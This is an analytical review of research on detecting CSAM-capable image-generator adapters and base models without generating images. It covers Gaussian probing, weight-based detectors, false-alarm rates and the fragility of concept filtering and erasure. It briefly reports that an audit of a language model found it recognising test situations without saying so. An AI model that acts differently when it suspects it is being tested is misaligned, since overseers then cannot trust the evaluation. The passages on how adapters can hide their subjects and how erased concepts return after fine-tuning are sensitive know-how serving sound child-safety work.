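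Even this would show only that the generator's activations differ between abuse images and other pictures given to it as input. A generator trained only on lawful pictures might well pass that test, because distinguishing an unusual picture is generally easier than generating it. Lawful access to labels would make the probe more accurate, but the probe would still not show whether the generator can produce such images.

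### Whole base models

Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether anyone can assess a pretrained base model without generating outputs. They say that scale and the lack of labels are bigger obstacles for base models than for adapters. An adapter can be compared with the same model without it, and platforms host thousands of adapters from which a classifier can learn. A base model has no earlier version to compare with, and base models are far fewer and differ in design. A classifier that sorted base models into capable and incapable would also need some models whose true status was known, and finding that out for CSAM would require an authorised direct test.

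Companies that study language models have gone much further in reading activations, though their methods also have limits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model had recognised some situations as tests without mentioning it.

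In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work to safety uses within six to 18 months. The team's tools now help monitor models in use, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools are for language models, so this judgement doesn't transfer directly to image generators. Still, a developer who claims that a model *cannot* draw something must have missed nothing, whereas a monitor can be useful if it catches only some problems. The developer's claim therefore requires something closer to the full understanding that the team no longer treats as its main goal.

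A lawful experiment could test how useful probes are for assessing base models. Researchers could train probes for "child" and "glasses" on all of Creţu and colleagues' generators, filtered and unfiltered, and check whether the scores track Q. With more such models, filtered to different degrees, they could estimate how often a model with a weak probe result has a high Q. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. A good result would still be evidence about glasses rather than illegal content, but without one there is little basis for treating a probe score as a measure of what a base model can produce.

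## Screening adapters by their response to random noise

Adapters are easier to assess than base models. Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn present a method called Gaussian probing in *Evaluation without Generation* (April 2026). The method feeds random noise to a model with an adapter attached and examines the model's activations. It identified every real CSAM adapter they tested.

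### A narrower question

A hosting platform wants to know whether an uploaded adapter could help somebody produce CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that an adapter has no capability in isolation, since what it does depends on how people use it. They therefore ask the narrower question of whether someone trained the adapter directly on CSAM.

That question is about how an adapter was trained, which is an imperfect guide to what it can do. In the team's experiments with lawful content, some adapters counted as "adult" after a single training step, which would hardly change what a model can draw. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of children counts as harmless, but Creţu and colleagues found that such training can restore a model's ability to depict children after its developer has filtered them out.

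### How Gaussian probing works

The method has five steps:

1. The auditor attaches the adapter to its base model.
2. The auditor draws a grid of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the normal starting point for a picture, and leaves the prompt empty.
3. The model denoises the grid over a series of steps, and the auditor records the activations at chosen layers each time.
4. The auditor repeats this with many grids and averages the recordings.
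5. A linear classifier, trained on adapters of known origin, uses the averages to label the adapter as ordinary, adult or CSAM.

In its simplest form, the average is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the adapter, νⱼ is the jth of m noise grids, T is the number of denoising steps, and Hₜ is the list of activations at step t. The inner sum averages over the steps for one grid, and the outer sum over the grids. With 512 grids and 30 steps, the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces 15,360 lists of 1,280 numbers, which the formula reduces to one list. Averaging cancels much of the variation between grids, leaving the adapter's consistent effect.

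Suriyakumar and colleagues give two reasons for using random noise. A diffusion model always starts from noise, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what users will type. The noise is also unrelated to the adapter's training, so it adds no clues about the training pictures or settings.

They also explain why activations might be more informative than the weights themselves. For a small change to the weights,

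H(Δ) − H(0) ≈ J × Δ

where H(0) is the base model's response without the adapter, and J records how sensitive each activation is to each weight. A change that the network barely responds to has little effect on the result, however large it looks in the file. A classifier that reads the weights directly would have to learn which changes matter.

The results also depend on which layers are recorded. In the experiments with lawful content on Stable Diffusion 1.5, recording from the text encoder as well as the denoising network raised the detection rate for target adapters by 28 percentage points. For the CSAM test, the team trained a separate classifier on each chosen layer and combined the classifiers' predictions.

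### Does it really avoid making an image?

Suriyakumar told Zewe that "we never run the model all the way to the end", and the method never uses the decoder. But recording activations over 30 denoising steps takes nearly all the computation needed to generate an image and produces an almost finished latent.

This could matter legally, because US and British law cover data that someone can convert into an image. Without a prompt, the latent may show nothing recognisable. But the method depends on the adapter's subject influencing the model even then, so an adapter trained intensively on abuse images might steer the latent towards them.

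An auditor who screens thousands of unknown uploads without requesting any content is in a much better legal position than one who types a prohibited prompt. The researchers say that authorised organisations held all the CSAM adapters and that the testing complied with the law. A platform without such an arrangement should ask a lawyer about the last few denoising steps, or find out whether the method works if denoising stops while the latent is still mostly noise.

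### Tests on lawful adapters

The team first trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, across Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. It varied the training settings at random so that a classifier couldn't use them to tell the two groups apart. For comparison, it trained classifiers on the adapters' raw weights, compressed to 256 numbers per layer.

Both methods were almost perfect when the training and test adapters came from the same picture collections. The team then held one ordinary and one adult collection out of training to test whether the classifiers could recognize adult content in general. Both methods still did well, but neither was consistently better.

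The team also tested whether each method could distinguish two collections of the same kind, such as two sets of ordinary photographs. A method that responds only to adult content should fail this test.

| Base model | Better on held-out collections | Gaussian probing on two collections of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Raw weights | Close to chance |
| SDXL | Gaussian probing | Partly able to distinguish them |
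| FLUX.1-dev | Raw weights | Close to chance |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, classifiers trained on raw weights could distinguish collections of the same kind. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that these classifiers rely on peculiarities of the datasets, while Gaussian probing mostly detects content. The evidence from these two base models supports the claim about Gaussian probing well. The claim about raw weights is less convincing, because a classifier that had learned only dataset peculiarities should have done badly on unseen collections, and the raw-weight classifiers did better on them than Gaussian probing. Raw weights probably encode both content and dataset peculiarities.

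A test on about 1,000 SDXL adapters from the hosting platform Civitai gave a better reason to distrust raw weights. Adult adapters there tended to have a higher rank than ordinary ones, with a median of 64 against 32, and their makers had typically trained them for longer. A classifier that saw only the overall size of the change in each layer did about as well as the one that used the compressed weights. The team then removed this clue from the test adapters:

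| Method | AUROC, original adapters | AUROC, clue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

This is good evidence that Gaussian probing doesn't depend on that shortcut. The paper describes the altered adapters as behaving as before, but this can be only roughly true, because the size of a change affects how strongly an adapter acts. The labels were also imperfect, because the team sorted adapters into ordinary and adult using descriptions, user flags and a classifier run on each adapter's sample pictures.

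### The test on CSAM adapters

The main test combined ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai with 126 CSAM adapters that the team accessed through authorised organisations: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. Gaussian probing labelled all 126 correctly. Classifiers that used the adapters' raw weights did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.87 on tasks involving CSAM adapters. The team attributes this to having few examples and many weights per adapter.

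Each adapter was classified by a model that hadn't trained on it, so the result isn't just memorisation. Still, the samples are small. The calculation for a clean test also works for a detector that misses nothing. It gives the largest miss rate that is compatible with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence:

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
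| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15.3% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 8.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4.0% |

These bounds assume that the adapters are independent, but one person may make several versions of an adapter from the same pictures. If the 18 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from six makers, and each maker's adapters always passed or failed together, the bound would be 39 per cent.

For FLUX, the team used only four noise grids per adapter instead of 512, because the model is large and the security rules limited computing. Other things being equal, this makes the random error in the average about 11 times as large. Using the same grids for every adapter reduces the problem. The test caught all 74 adapters, which suggests that four grids were enough to detect them, but four may not have been enough to avoid false alarms.

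### "100 percent accurate"

Zewe's article says the procedure identified CSAM adapters "with 100 percent accuracy" and determines whether a model can produce CSAM. tportal's *Novi test razotkriva opasne AI modele bez stvaranja ilegalnog sadržaja*, a Croatian news report, repeats both claims.

The 100 per cent is only the true positive rate. A classifier that labelled every adapter as CSAM would get the same score. Accuracy also counts mistakes on lawful adapters, and Gaussian probing made some. The second claim replaces the narrow question about training with the broad one about capability, which the researchers had deliberately set aside. The paper is more careful than the coverage, saying that the results show the groups can be separated "under the current data conditions" and are not a claim of near-perfect detection in deployment.

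This caution is warranted because the classifier could be detecting where an adapter came from as well as what it was trained on. The lawful adapters came from Civitai, but the team withholds the source of the CSAM adapters. If those came from somewhere else, they might share other features, such as a popular modified version of the base model or one community's training habits. The team checked for this kind of shortcut with ordinary and adult collections, but reports no equivalent check for CSAM.

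It also gives no separate result for lawful adapters trained on pictures of children. These would be the hardest lawful adapters to classify correctly, and a platform would need to know how often the classifier flags them.

### False alarms at platform scale

The paper's text gives the classifier's false positive rates for FLUX as 4.21 per cent of ordinary adapters and 1.90 per cent of adult adapters. A figure caption gives rates of under 1 per cent of ordinary adapters for the other two base models, and 2 to 4 per cent of adult adapters. The figures are consistent if the caption rounds FLUX's 1.90 per cent up to 2.

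| Lawful adapters screened | Wrongly labelled as CSAM | False flags per 100,000 uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL | under 1% | under 1,000 |
| Adult, Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL | about 2–4% | about 2,000–4,000 |
| Ordinary, FLUX.1-dev | 4.21% | 4,210 |
| Adult, FLUX.1-dev | 1.90% | 1,900 |

The FLUX rows may matter most, because Africa and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the adapters they surveyed used that family. The rates are uncertain. If the team tested about 500 ordinary FLUX adapters, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 6 per cent.

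Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged adult adapters may have been mislabeled and actually trained on CSAM, which would make those flags correct. That is possible, but it wouldn't explain why the classifier flagged more than twice as many ordinary FLUX adapters as adult ones. The team treats the flags on ordinary adapters as errors.

How far a reviewer can trust a flag also depends on how many uploads are abusive, which nobody knows. Civitai's own figures give a rough idea. The company reported blocking more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM by October 2024, about six months after it joined Thorn's commitments, and removing five to ten problematic models a month (Thorn, 2025). Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) gives a total of 282 removed models that could produce CSAM or other sexually exploitative material about children. Thorn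 didn't verify these numbers, which exclude any abusive models Civitai missed.

The blocked uploads and removals come to roughly 75 a month. If a platform receives 5,000 uploads a month, in line with Zewe's "thousands", that is 1,500 per 100,000 uploads. RunPod, a cloud company that trains adapters for Civitai's users, counts 868,069 adapters trained in one month, published or not, so 75 would be about nine per 100,000 adapters trained.

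The next table shows the chance that a flag is correct across most of this range, assuming that the classifier catches every abusive adapter:

| Abusive adapters per 100,000 lawful ones | Correct flags if 1% of lawful adapters are flagged | Correct flags if 4.21% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 422 |
| 100 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 43 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |

A flag is still valuable evidence. At a false positive rate of 4.21 per cent, it makes the odds that someone trained the adapter on CSAM about 24 times higher, a far larger increase than a failure on Thorn's two checks could produce. But if only ten adapters in 100,000 are abusive, the odds are still hundreds to one against a flagged adapter being one of them.

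At that base rate, most flags would be correct only if the false positive rate were below 0.01 per cent. Demonstrating this would require testing about 30,000 lawful adapters without a single false flag. The published rates come from choosing the most likely of the three labels. A platform could instead require a higher score before flagging an adapter. This would reduce false alarms but might miss some CSAM adapters, and the paper's samples are too small to estimate how many.

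Screening all 868,069 newly trained adapters would produce between 8,700 and 36,500 false flags a month to review, at the two rates in the table. These would add to the roughly 1,200 user reports a month that Civitai received about model violations of all kinds. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) records 11,048 such reports in about nine months.

The amount of computation is easier to control. Testing an adapter on 512 noise grids takes about as much computation as generating 512 pictures without decoding them, which is a lot when repeated for hundreds of thousands of adapters. Using four grids takes little computation. RunPod says it already generates three preview pictures for each adapter it trains for Civitai, so four grids would roughly double the work of generating previews.

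### What a platform can do with a flag

A reviewer who suspects CSAM can't resolve a doubtful flag by generating pictures. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding what an adapter's maker trained it to draw, even if the maker hid it. The method first searches for revealing prompts by comparing them with the adapter's weights, then generates pictures from the best candidates to confirm the result. The reviewer can't use the second stage. Even the first could give the platform a list of working prompts for CSAM, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

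Reviewers can still examine the description, the sample pictures and the uploader's history. They can also run a second detector that makes different mistakes. Africa and colleagues found that, on lawful subjects, combining Gaussian probing with reading the weights worked better than either method alone.

A platform could instead refuse to host any flagged adapter. At the published rates, this would wrongly reject about one in 24 ordinary FLUX adapters. Some platforms might accept that, since losing a drawing style is a small harm compared with distributing a tool for abuse. Reporting every flagged uploader to the authorities would be much harder to justify, because most of them could be innocent. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could become censorship without clear policies and human oversight. A fair compromise might be to hold flagged uploads privately and let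 their makers appeal, for instance by providing their training images.

### Limits

The team tested only one kind of deliberate manipulation and says others need much more research. It asks researchers who find weaknesses to report them privately first, because organisations may already be deploying the method with Thorn. This request is sensible, but it means outsiders may not know how easily an uploader could evade the version in use.

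Outsiders can't check the main result either. The paper doesn't disclose where the CSAM adapters came from, how they were verified or how many makers they represent. Publishing those details could help offenders find the adapters, so withholding them is justified. But several of the researchers work at Thorn, which has an interest in the method's success, so independent confirmation would be valuable. A police force or hotline with its own collection of these adapters could run the classifier and publish only the counts. If Gaussian probing detected all of 200 independent examples for one base model, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall to about 1.5 per cent.

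Each base model also needs its own classifier. When a new generator becomes popular, someone with lawful access must collect enough CSAM adapters for it before classifier training can begin. Offenders could use the new model during that delay.

A clean result applies only to the adapter. If someone attaches a harmless landscape adapter to a base model that can already produce CSAM, the adapter should pass even though the combination may be dangerous. Zewe reports that the researchers hope to extend the method to unadapted base models.

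The study also excludes merged models and adapters that become harmful only in combination. For example, one adapter might specialise in children's faces and another in adult sexual content, though neither was trained on CSAM. Checking every pair is impractical because 1,000 adapters form 499,500 pairs, and a classifier trained on single adapters might not recognise a harmful pair.

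## Screening adapters by their weights alone

Gaussian probing has to run the base model with each adapter attached, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a method that reads only the adapter's file. In July 2026, Africa and colleagues at AISI reported that simple linear algebra on the weights could usually identify what kind of subject someone had trained an adapter to depict. Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, had already proposed inspecting parameters as one layer of a screening scheme, but left controlled experiments to future work. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains the institute's focus on misuse after models are released.

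### What uploaders' descriptions leave out

Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 adapters and traced the gaps in their training records largely to the training software. One popular program records the settings and captions in full, while a more widely used one records very little, so a sparse record isn't evidence of bad intent. The researchers could identify the base model for 98 per cent of the adapters, but knowing the base model doesn't reveal what an adapter depicts.

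Among the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, only 22 showed the full pattern of one known way to hide a subject. This isn't very reassuring, because anyone hiding something could leave the records out. The survey also didn't compare descriptions with what the adapters produce, so it shows that descriptions are often incomplete but can't show how often they are false.

### An adapter's main direction

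For each layer an adapter changes, the update BA, the product of two thin matrices, is a sum of simple terms, ordered from strongest to weakest:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is the pattern in the layer's input that triggers the change, u is the direction the change adds to the layer's output, and σ is the strength of the change. The method keeps only u₁, the leading left singular vector.

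Take a toy layer that receives three numbers and puts out two. Suppose B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (1, 2, 2), so that BA has the rows (3, 6, 6) and (4, 8, 8). For the input (1, 1, 0), A gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the adapter adds 3 × (3, 4) = (9, 12) to the output. For the input (2, −1, 0), A gives zero and the adapter adds nothing. Whatever the input, the addition is a multiple of (3, 4). Scaled to a length of 1, this direction is u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and the update has a single term:

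BA = 15 × (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ × (1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Dividing the whole update by four reduces its strength from 15 to 3.75 but leaves both directions unchanged. A classifier that reads only u₁ therefore can't rely on the size of the update, which misled the raw-weight classifiers on Civitai's adapters, where adult adapters tended to make larger changes.

Reading B and A directly can also make one adapter look like two different ones. The column (6, 8) and the row (0.5, 1, 1), for example, give exactly the same update as before. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on adapters trained on celebrity photographs. Three classifiers that read the stored matrices predicted facial attributes with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Two methods that accounted for the ambiguity scored about 0.90.

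A real adapter of rank 16 has up to 16 terms per layer. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Africa and colleagues took u₁ from 16 layers through which the prompt influences the picture. They joined these vectors into one list of 12,480 numbers per adapter and trained ordinary classifiers on the lists.

### Seven harmless subjects

The main benchmark has 957 adapters that the team trained on lawful pictures: 300 on faces of different ages, 300 on genera from a wildlife collection, and the rest on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The team varied the training settings at random, and a classifier did no better than chance at predicting those settings from u₁.

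The method's average AUROC across the seven types was 0.976. When the classifier had to assign each adapter to a single type, its accuracy averaged only about 76 per cent across the types, because it often confused similar ones such as birds and scenes. Separate detectors for SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell scored higher, at 0.997 and 1.000.

The team also compared u₁ with other summaries of the same weights:

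| What the classifier read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Three strongest output directions per layer | 0.985 |
| Strongest output direction (u₁) | 0.979 |
| Strengths of the top eight terms, no directions | 0.959 |
| Overall size of the change per layer | 0.850 |
| Strongest input direction (v₁) | 0.822 |

The researchers point out that one direction per layer holds nearly all the useful information. But a classifier that did not use directions still reached 0.959, which suggests that the benchmark is fairly easy. Each subject type came from its own picture collection, so a classifier could score well by recognising the collection.

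Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, shows how misleading screening by weights alone can be. Rane trained 36 adapters for a small language model on 18 datasets and summarised their weights by size and strength. A classifier always identified which dataset an adapter was trained on. But for datasets the classifier had never trained on, it named the correct subject area only 42 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

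Africa and colleagues tested whether u₁ encodes the subject or the source using birds, which appear in two of their collections. A detector trained on birds from both scored 0.957. When trained on one collection and tested on the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which was used for training. The researchers conclude that u₁ encodes the subject rather than the source. The drop suggests that it encodes some of both, though part of the drop may be because one collection contained only woodpeckers.

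### Age as a training proxy

The researchers couldn't train a detector on CSAM adapters, so they trained one to tell adapters apart by a lawful difference, the age of the faces in their training data, and hoped the method would also work for CSAM. Their 300 adapters were each trained on computer-generated faces of one age class (child, youth or adult), and the method distinguished the classes with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from a single collection, so differences between collections can't explain this result. However, the paper reports no test on faces from a second collection, and the bird results suggest the score would fall in such a test.

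The age classes also don't match the law. *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024), the source of the faces, defines a child as 0 to 14, a youth as 15 to 24 and an adult as 25 to 44. The "youth" class therefore mixes 16-year-olds with 22-year-olds, and training on it doesn't teach a detector to tell them apart. Software estimated the ages of the generated faces. The pictures are also cropped to the face, so the detector learned nothing about bodies.

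Other research makes it plausible that weights encode such attributes. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, studied adapters that each reproduce one invented person, sampled from a public set of about 65,000. They fitted a direction in the weights that corresponds to baldness. When they moved an adapter along it, the person in the picture gradually lost their hair and otherwise looked much the same. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's score, because changing the weights changed the picture.

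A platform also needs a detector that doesn't flag unrelated uploads. The age detector gave no confident answer (above 70 per cent) for any of the 627 adapters of birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. By the calculation used for any test with no errors, the true rate of confident errors on such adapters could still be as high as 0.48 per cent, or 480 in every 100,000.

The age detector also gave no confident answer for 100 adapters trained on people, which the researchers count as another success. Whether it was one depends on the ages of the people in the training pictures. If most of the adapters were trained on adults, a good detector should have classified them as adult, and its failure to do so would mean that it recognises age only in adapters much like its training examples. The adapters have no age labels, so the result doesn't show whether the detector succeeded.

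In another test, the team trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child pictures, with 10 to 90 per cent showing children. The detector's "child" score rose with that share, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the two always rise together). The score passed its halfway point when about 55 per cent of the pictures showed children, so an adapter trained mostly on adult pictures would usually score below that point. A platform could use a lower threshold, but would then flag more innocent adapters.

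### When the subject is hidden

Africa and colleagues also built 60 adapters that, during ordinary use, concealed what they had learned about age. The AUROC across the three classes was 0.83 for these adapters, compared with 1.00 for matching adapters without this concealment. For the concealing adapters, it was 0.96 for the child class and 0.68 for the youth class.

The paper compares these scores with a "chance floor" of 0.33, the accuracy of random guessing among three classes. But chance for an AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the number of classes. Against 0.5, the child result is still strong, but the youth result is weak. The classifier also seems to have been trained on other adapters that hid their subject in the same way, and a platform might not have such examples.

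The signal remained detectable despite rescaling, lower numerical precision and random noise as large as the weights. Two other manipulations were moderately effective against the detector, and the researchers withheld the details. They also didn't test the method on changes to the text encoder, though about half of the adapters with detailed records include such changes.

### Comparison with Gaussian probing

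The team ran its own version of Gaussian probing on the same kinds of lawful adapters:

| Task | Weights alone (u₁) | Gaussian probing | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven subject types | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.993–0.995 |
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 | not reported |
| Genus | 0.987 | 0.860 | not reported |

Gaussian probing was better on birds, scenes and textures, and u₁ was better on age, genus, objects and land cover. The comparison may be unfair to Gaussian probing because the team recorded activations only from the middle of the network, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues needed several layers to get the best results.

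Screening with u₁ takes much less computation than Gaussian probing. In this comparison, Gaussian probing ran 30 denoising steps on each of 1,024 noise grids, or 30,720 steps per adapter, while u₁ can be computed on an ordinary processor. Reading the weights also creates no latent, so it avoids the legal question of whether a nearly finished latent counts as an image. But holding a suspect adapter may still be an offence in Britain once the new law is in force.

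Like Gaussian probing, the method needs a separate detector for each base model. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) helps explain why by showing that the directions of adapters' updates reflect the base model they were trained on, and that updates from different base models are nearly at right angles. The mixture and hidden-subject tests used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, the base model for 4 per cent of the surveyed adapters.

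### Would it recognise an abusive adapter?

All this evidence comes from harmless adapters. To use the detector against CSAM, a platform has to assume that a classifier trained on age differences in ordinary faces will also respond to an adapter that combines children with sexual content. Africa and colleagues didn't test this and say their results don't guarantee it.

The paper presents the mixture experiment as evidence for the assumption, but every mixture combined two kinds of picture covered by the detector's training. An abusive adapter would add a kind of content absent from that training.

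The detector may miss adapters trained on abuse images. The vector u₁ describes the strongest change in each layer, and most base models can already draw children, so this training might mainly change how the model draws sexual acts, a particular victim's face or a photographic style, with apparent age only a minor part of the update. The detector might then give the same uncertain answer that it gives for woodpeckers. Giving uncertain answers on unfamiliar content keeps false alarms down, but it also means that a low score can't clear an adapter.

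A high score is ambiguous too, because an adapter for innocent pictures of children, such as storybook illustrations or school uniforms, should also score as "child". Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 uploads include 1,000 innocent adapters of this kind and ten abusive ones. Even a detector that recognised child subjects perfectly would flag all 1,010, of which only ten would be abusive.

Adding a detector for adult sexual content could narrow the search to adapters that trigger both detectors. Nobody appears to have tested whether both signals would remain detectable in one adapter, where a single direction per layer would have to represent both.

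Researchers could lawfully test part of the assumption by using adults of different ages. They would train a detector on harmless faces of people aged 25 to 44 and over 65, then apply it to adapters trained on consensual sexual content showing those two groups. If the detector couldn't tell the two groups of adapters apart, there would be little reason to trust the approach with children. Success would make the approach more credible, though still unproven for CSAM.

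The organisations that gave Suriyakumar and colleagues access to 126 real CSAM adapters could test the assumption directly, and could also train a detector on those adapters instead of relying on age. The computing limits that restricted Gaussian probing on the FLUX adapters would hardly affect using u₁.

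## Claims that the ability has been removed

A developer that releases its own model may want to claim that the model cannot produce CSAM because a necessary concept was never in the training data, or because engineers erased it from the model after training. If the weights are open, the claim must hold even after people alter the model using few resources.

### Keeping a concept out of training

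Before releasing a small version of its generator GLIDE in 2021, OpenAI removed pictures of people from a dataset of several hundred million images, along with some violent pictures and hate symbols. Its testers then tried adversarial prompts and never got a recognisable human, according to *GLIDE* (2021).

The paper reports two gaps. The released model could still fill in parts of existing pictures, and those pictures might show people. It also produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery when paired with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text and that OpenAI had trained on unfiltered data. But CLIP did about as well with an unrelated public generator, so releasing the filtered model added little to what people could already do.

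Few customers want a generator that can't draw people, so Stability AI tried a narrower restriction with Stable Diffusion 2 in late 2022. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says that an automated filter removed adult content from the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child safety as the reason, writing, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*). NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content. Thorn's rule about composition is based on the same reasoning.

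The filter also removed so many ordinary pictures of people that users struggled to generate such pictures. Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks for version 2.1, as its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts through version 2.0 and found that it could still draw nudity. *MACE* (2024) used a test of the same size and found that version 2.1 drew only slightly less nudity than the unfiltered version 1.4. The second result slightly understates what filtering can do, since 2.1 had the looser filter. A developer could reasonably reply to both results that a better filter would have worked.

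### The perfect-filter test

Creţu and colleagues tested that reply. No one can clean a web-scale dataset perfectly, so they looked for a concept that could not have been in the training data. They chose Sprigatito, a green, cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model is therefore equivalent to one whose training data was perfectly filtered for Sprigatito.

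The team first prompted the model with the name of the character Sprigatito and with 20 written descriptions, trying each five times, and never got the character. They then trained the model briefly on 200 pictures of Sprigatito found through an image search and asked for Sprigatito wearing glasses. The model produced this in 87 of 100 attempts. At that rate, two attempts give at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

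The name may have helped the model, because "gatito" is Spanish for "small cat", so the team repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled into a meaningless word. A lighter version of the training brought the character back but didn't reliably combine it with glasses. A fuller version succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

The test has limits. Only one member of the team judged the pictures, and a cartoon character with a fixed appearance is probably easier to learn than "child" or "sexual conduct", which vary widely. The model could also already generate cats and cartoons, but a generator trained without images of children could still generate adults, which is at least as good a starting point.

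The model failed to produce the character on more than 100 prompts, which would normally be fairly good evidence that it lacked the ability. That claim was true, since the model had never learned the character, but brief further training still made the claim worthless.

Evidence from language models is more encouraging for filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews studies in which developers removed text about biological threats before training. Some of the resulting models resisted thousands of steps of further training on the missing subject. But the review also finds that filtering works best when it removes a whole technical field, and much less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Drawing a certain kind of person or body seems closer to the second category, because a few hundred pictures can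 convey most of what the model needs. This is a guess, and nobody appears to have compared the two categories directly in image models.

### Removing knowledge or blocking the path to it

Retraining a large generator is expensive, so many researchers work on concept erasure, which adjusts the weights of a finished model until it stops drawing a chosen concept. This can work very well on ordinary prompts. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports erasing over 93 per cent of the explicit content that the original Stable Diffusion produced on a standard set of prompts.

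It is hard to tell from such a result what happened inside the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) points out that a diffusion model given a nonsense prompt still draws something coherent. So if an erased model draws a beach when asked for a dog, it may no longer be able to represent dogs, which the paper calls destruction, or it may have stopped connecting the word to what it learned about them, which the paper calls avoidance. A tester who only prompts the model with the word "dog" can't tell which happened.

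To tell them apart, Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased 13 concepts: ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and three artists' styles. Then they looked for each concept in several ways. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in the pictures, and how well each model could still draw other things:

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Inputs optimised by software | Completing a picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
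|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

With ordinary prompts, every method looks like a success, and a tester would have little reason to prefer one over another. The next two columns show that several of them had mostly removed the catalogue card. (The third test is a little generous to the concept, because the original model has already settled part of the picture, but gradient ascent still scored only 3.2 per cent on it.)

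The last column shows that the three most resistant erasure methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A company that sells a general-purpose generator therefore has a commercial reason to choose a method from the bottom of the table, and its model will still pass a test with ordinary prompts.

Passing one of the harder tests doesn't prove that a concept has been removed either. In some cases, another test that used neither optimised inputs nor a partly finished picture recovered a concept that the optimised inputs had not. None of these tests changed the erased model's weights, so even the top row shows only that the concept was hard to reach with those weights.

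### Erased concepts that come back

Further training can undo erasure even when nobody intends it to. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion and then trained the models on other subjects of the same general kind, without choosing pictures to undermine the erasure. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of different celebrities, as a hobbyist might.

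For version 1.4, the table gives the share of test pictures that showed the erased content before and after this training. It leaves out two of the seven methods, both of which had erased the celebrities poorly to begin with.

| Erasure method | 100 celebrities | Cars, ships and birds | Violence, hate, self-harm and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
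| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

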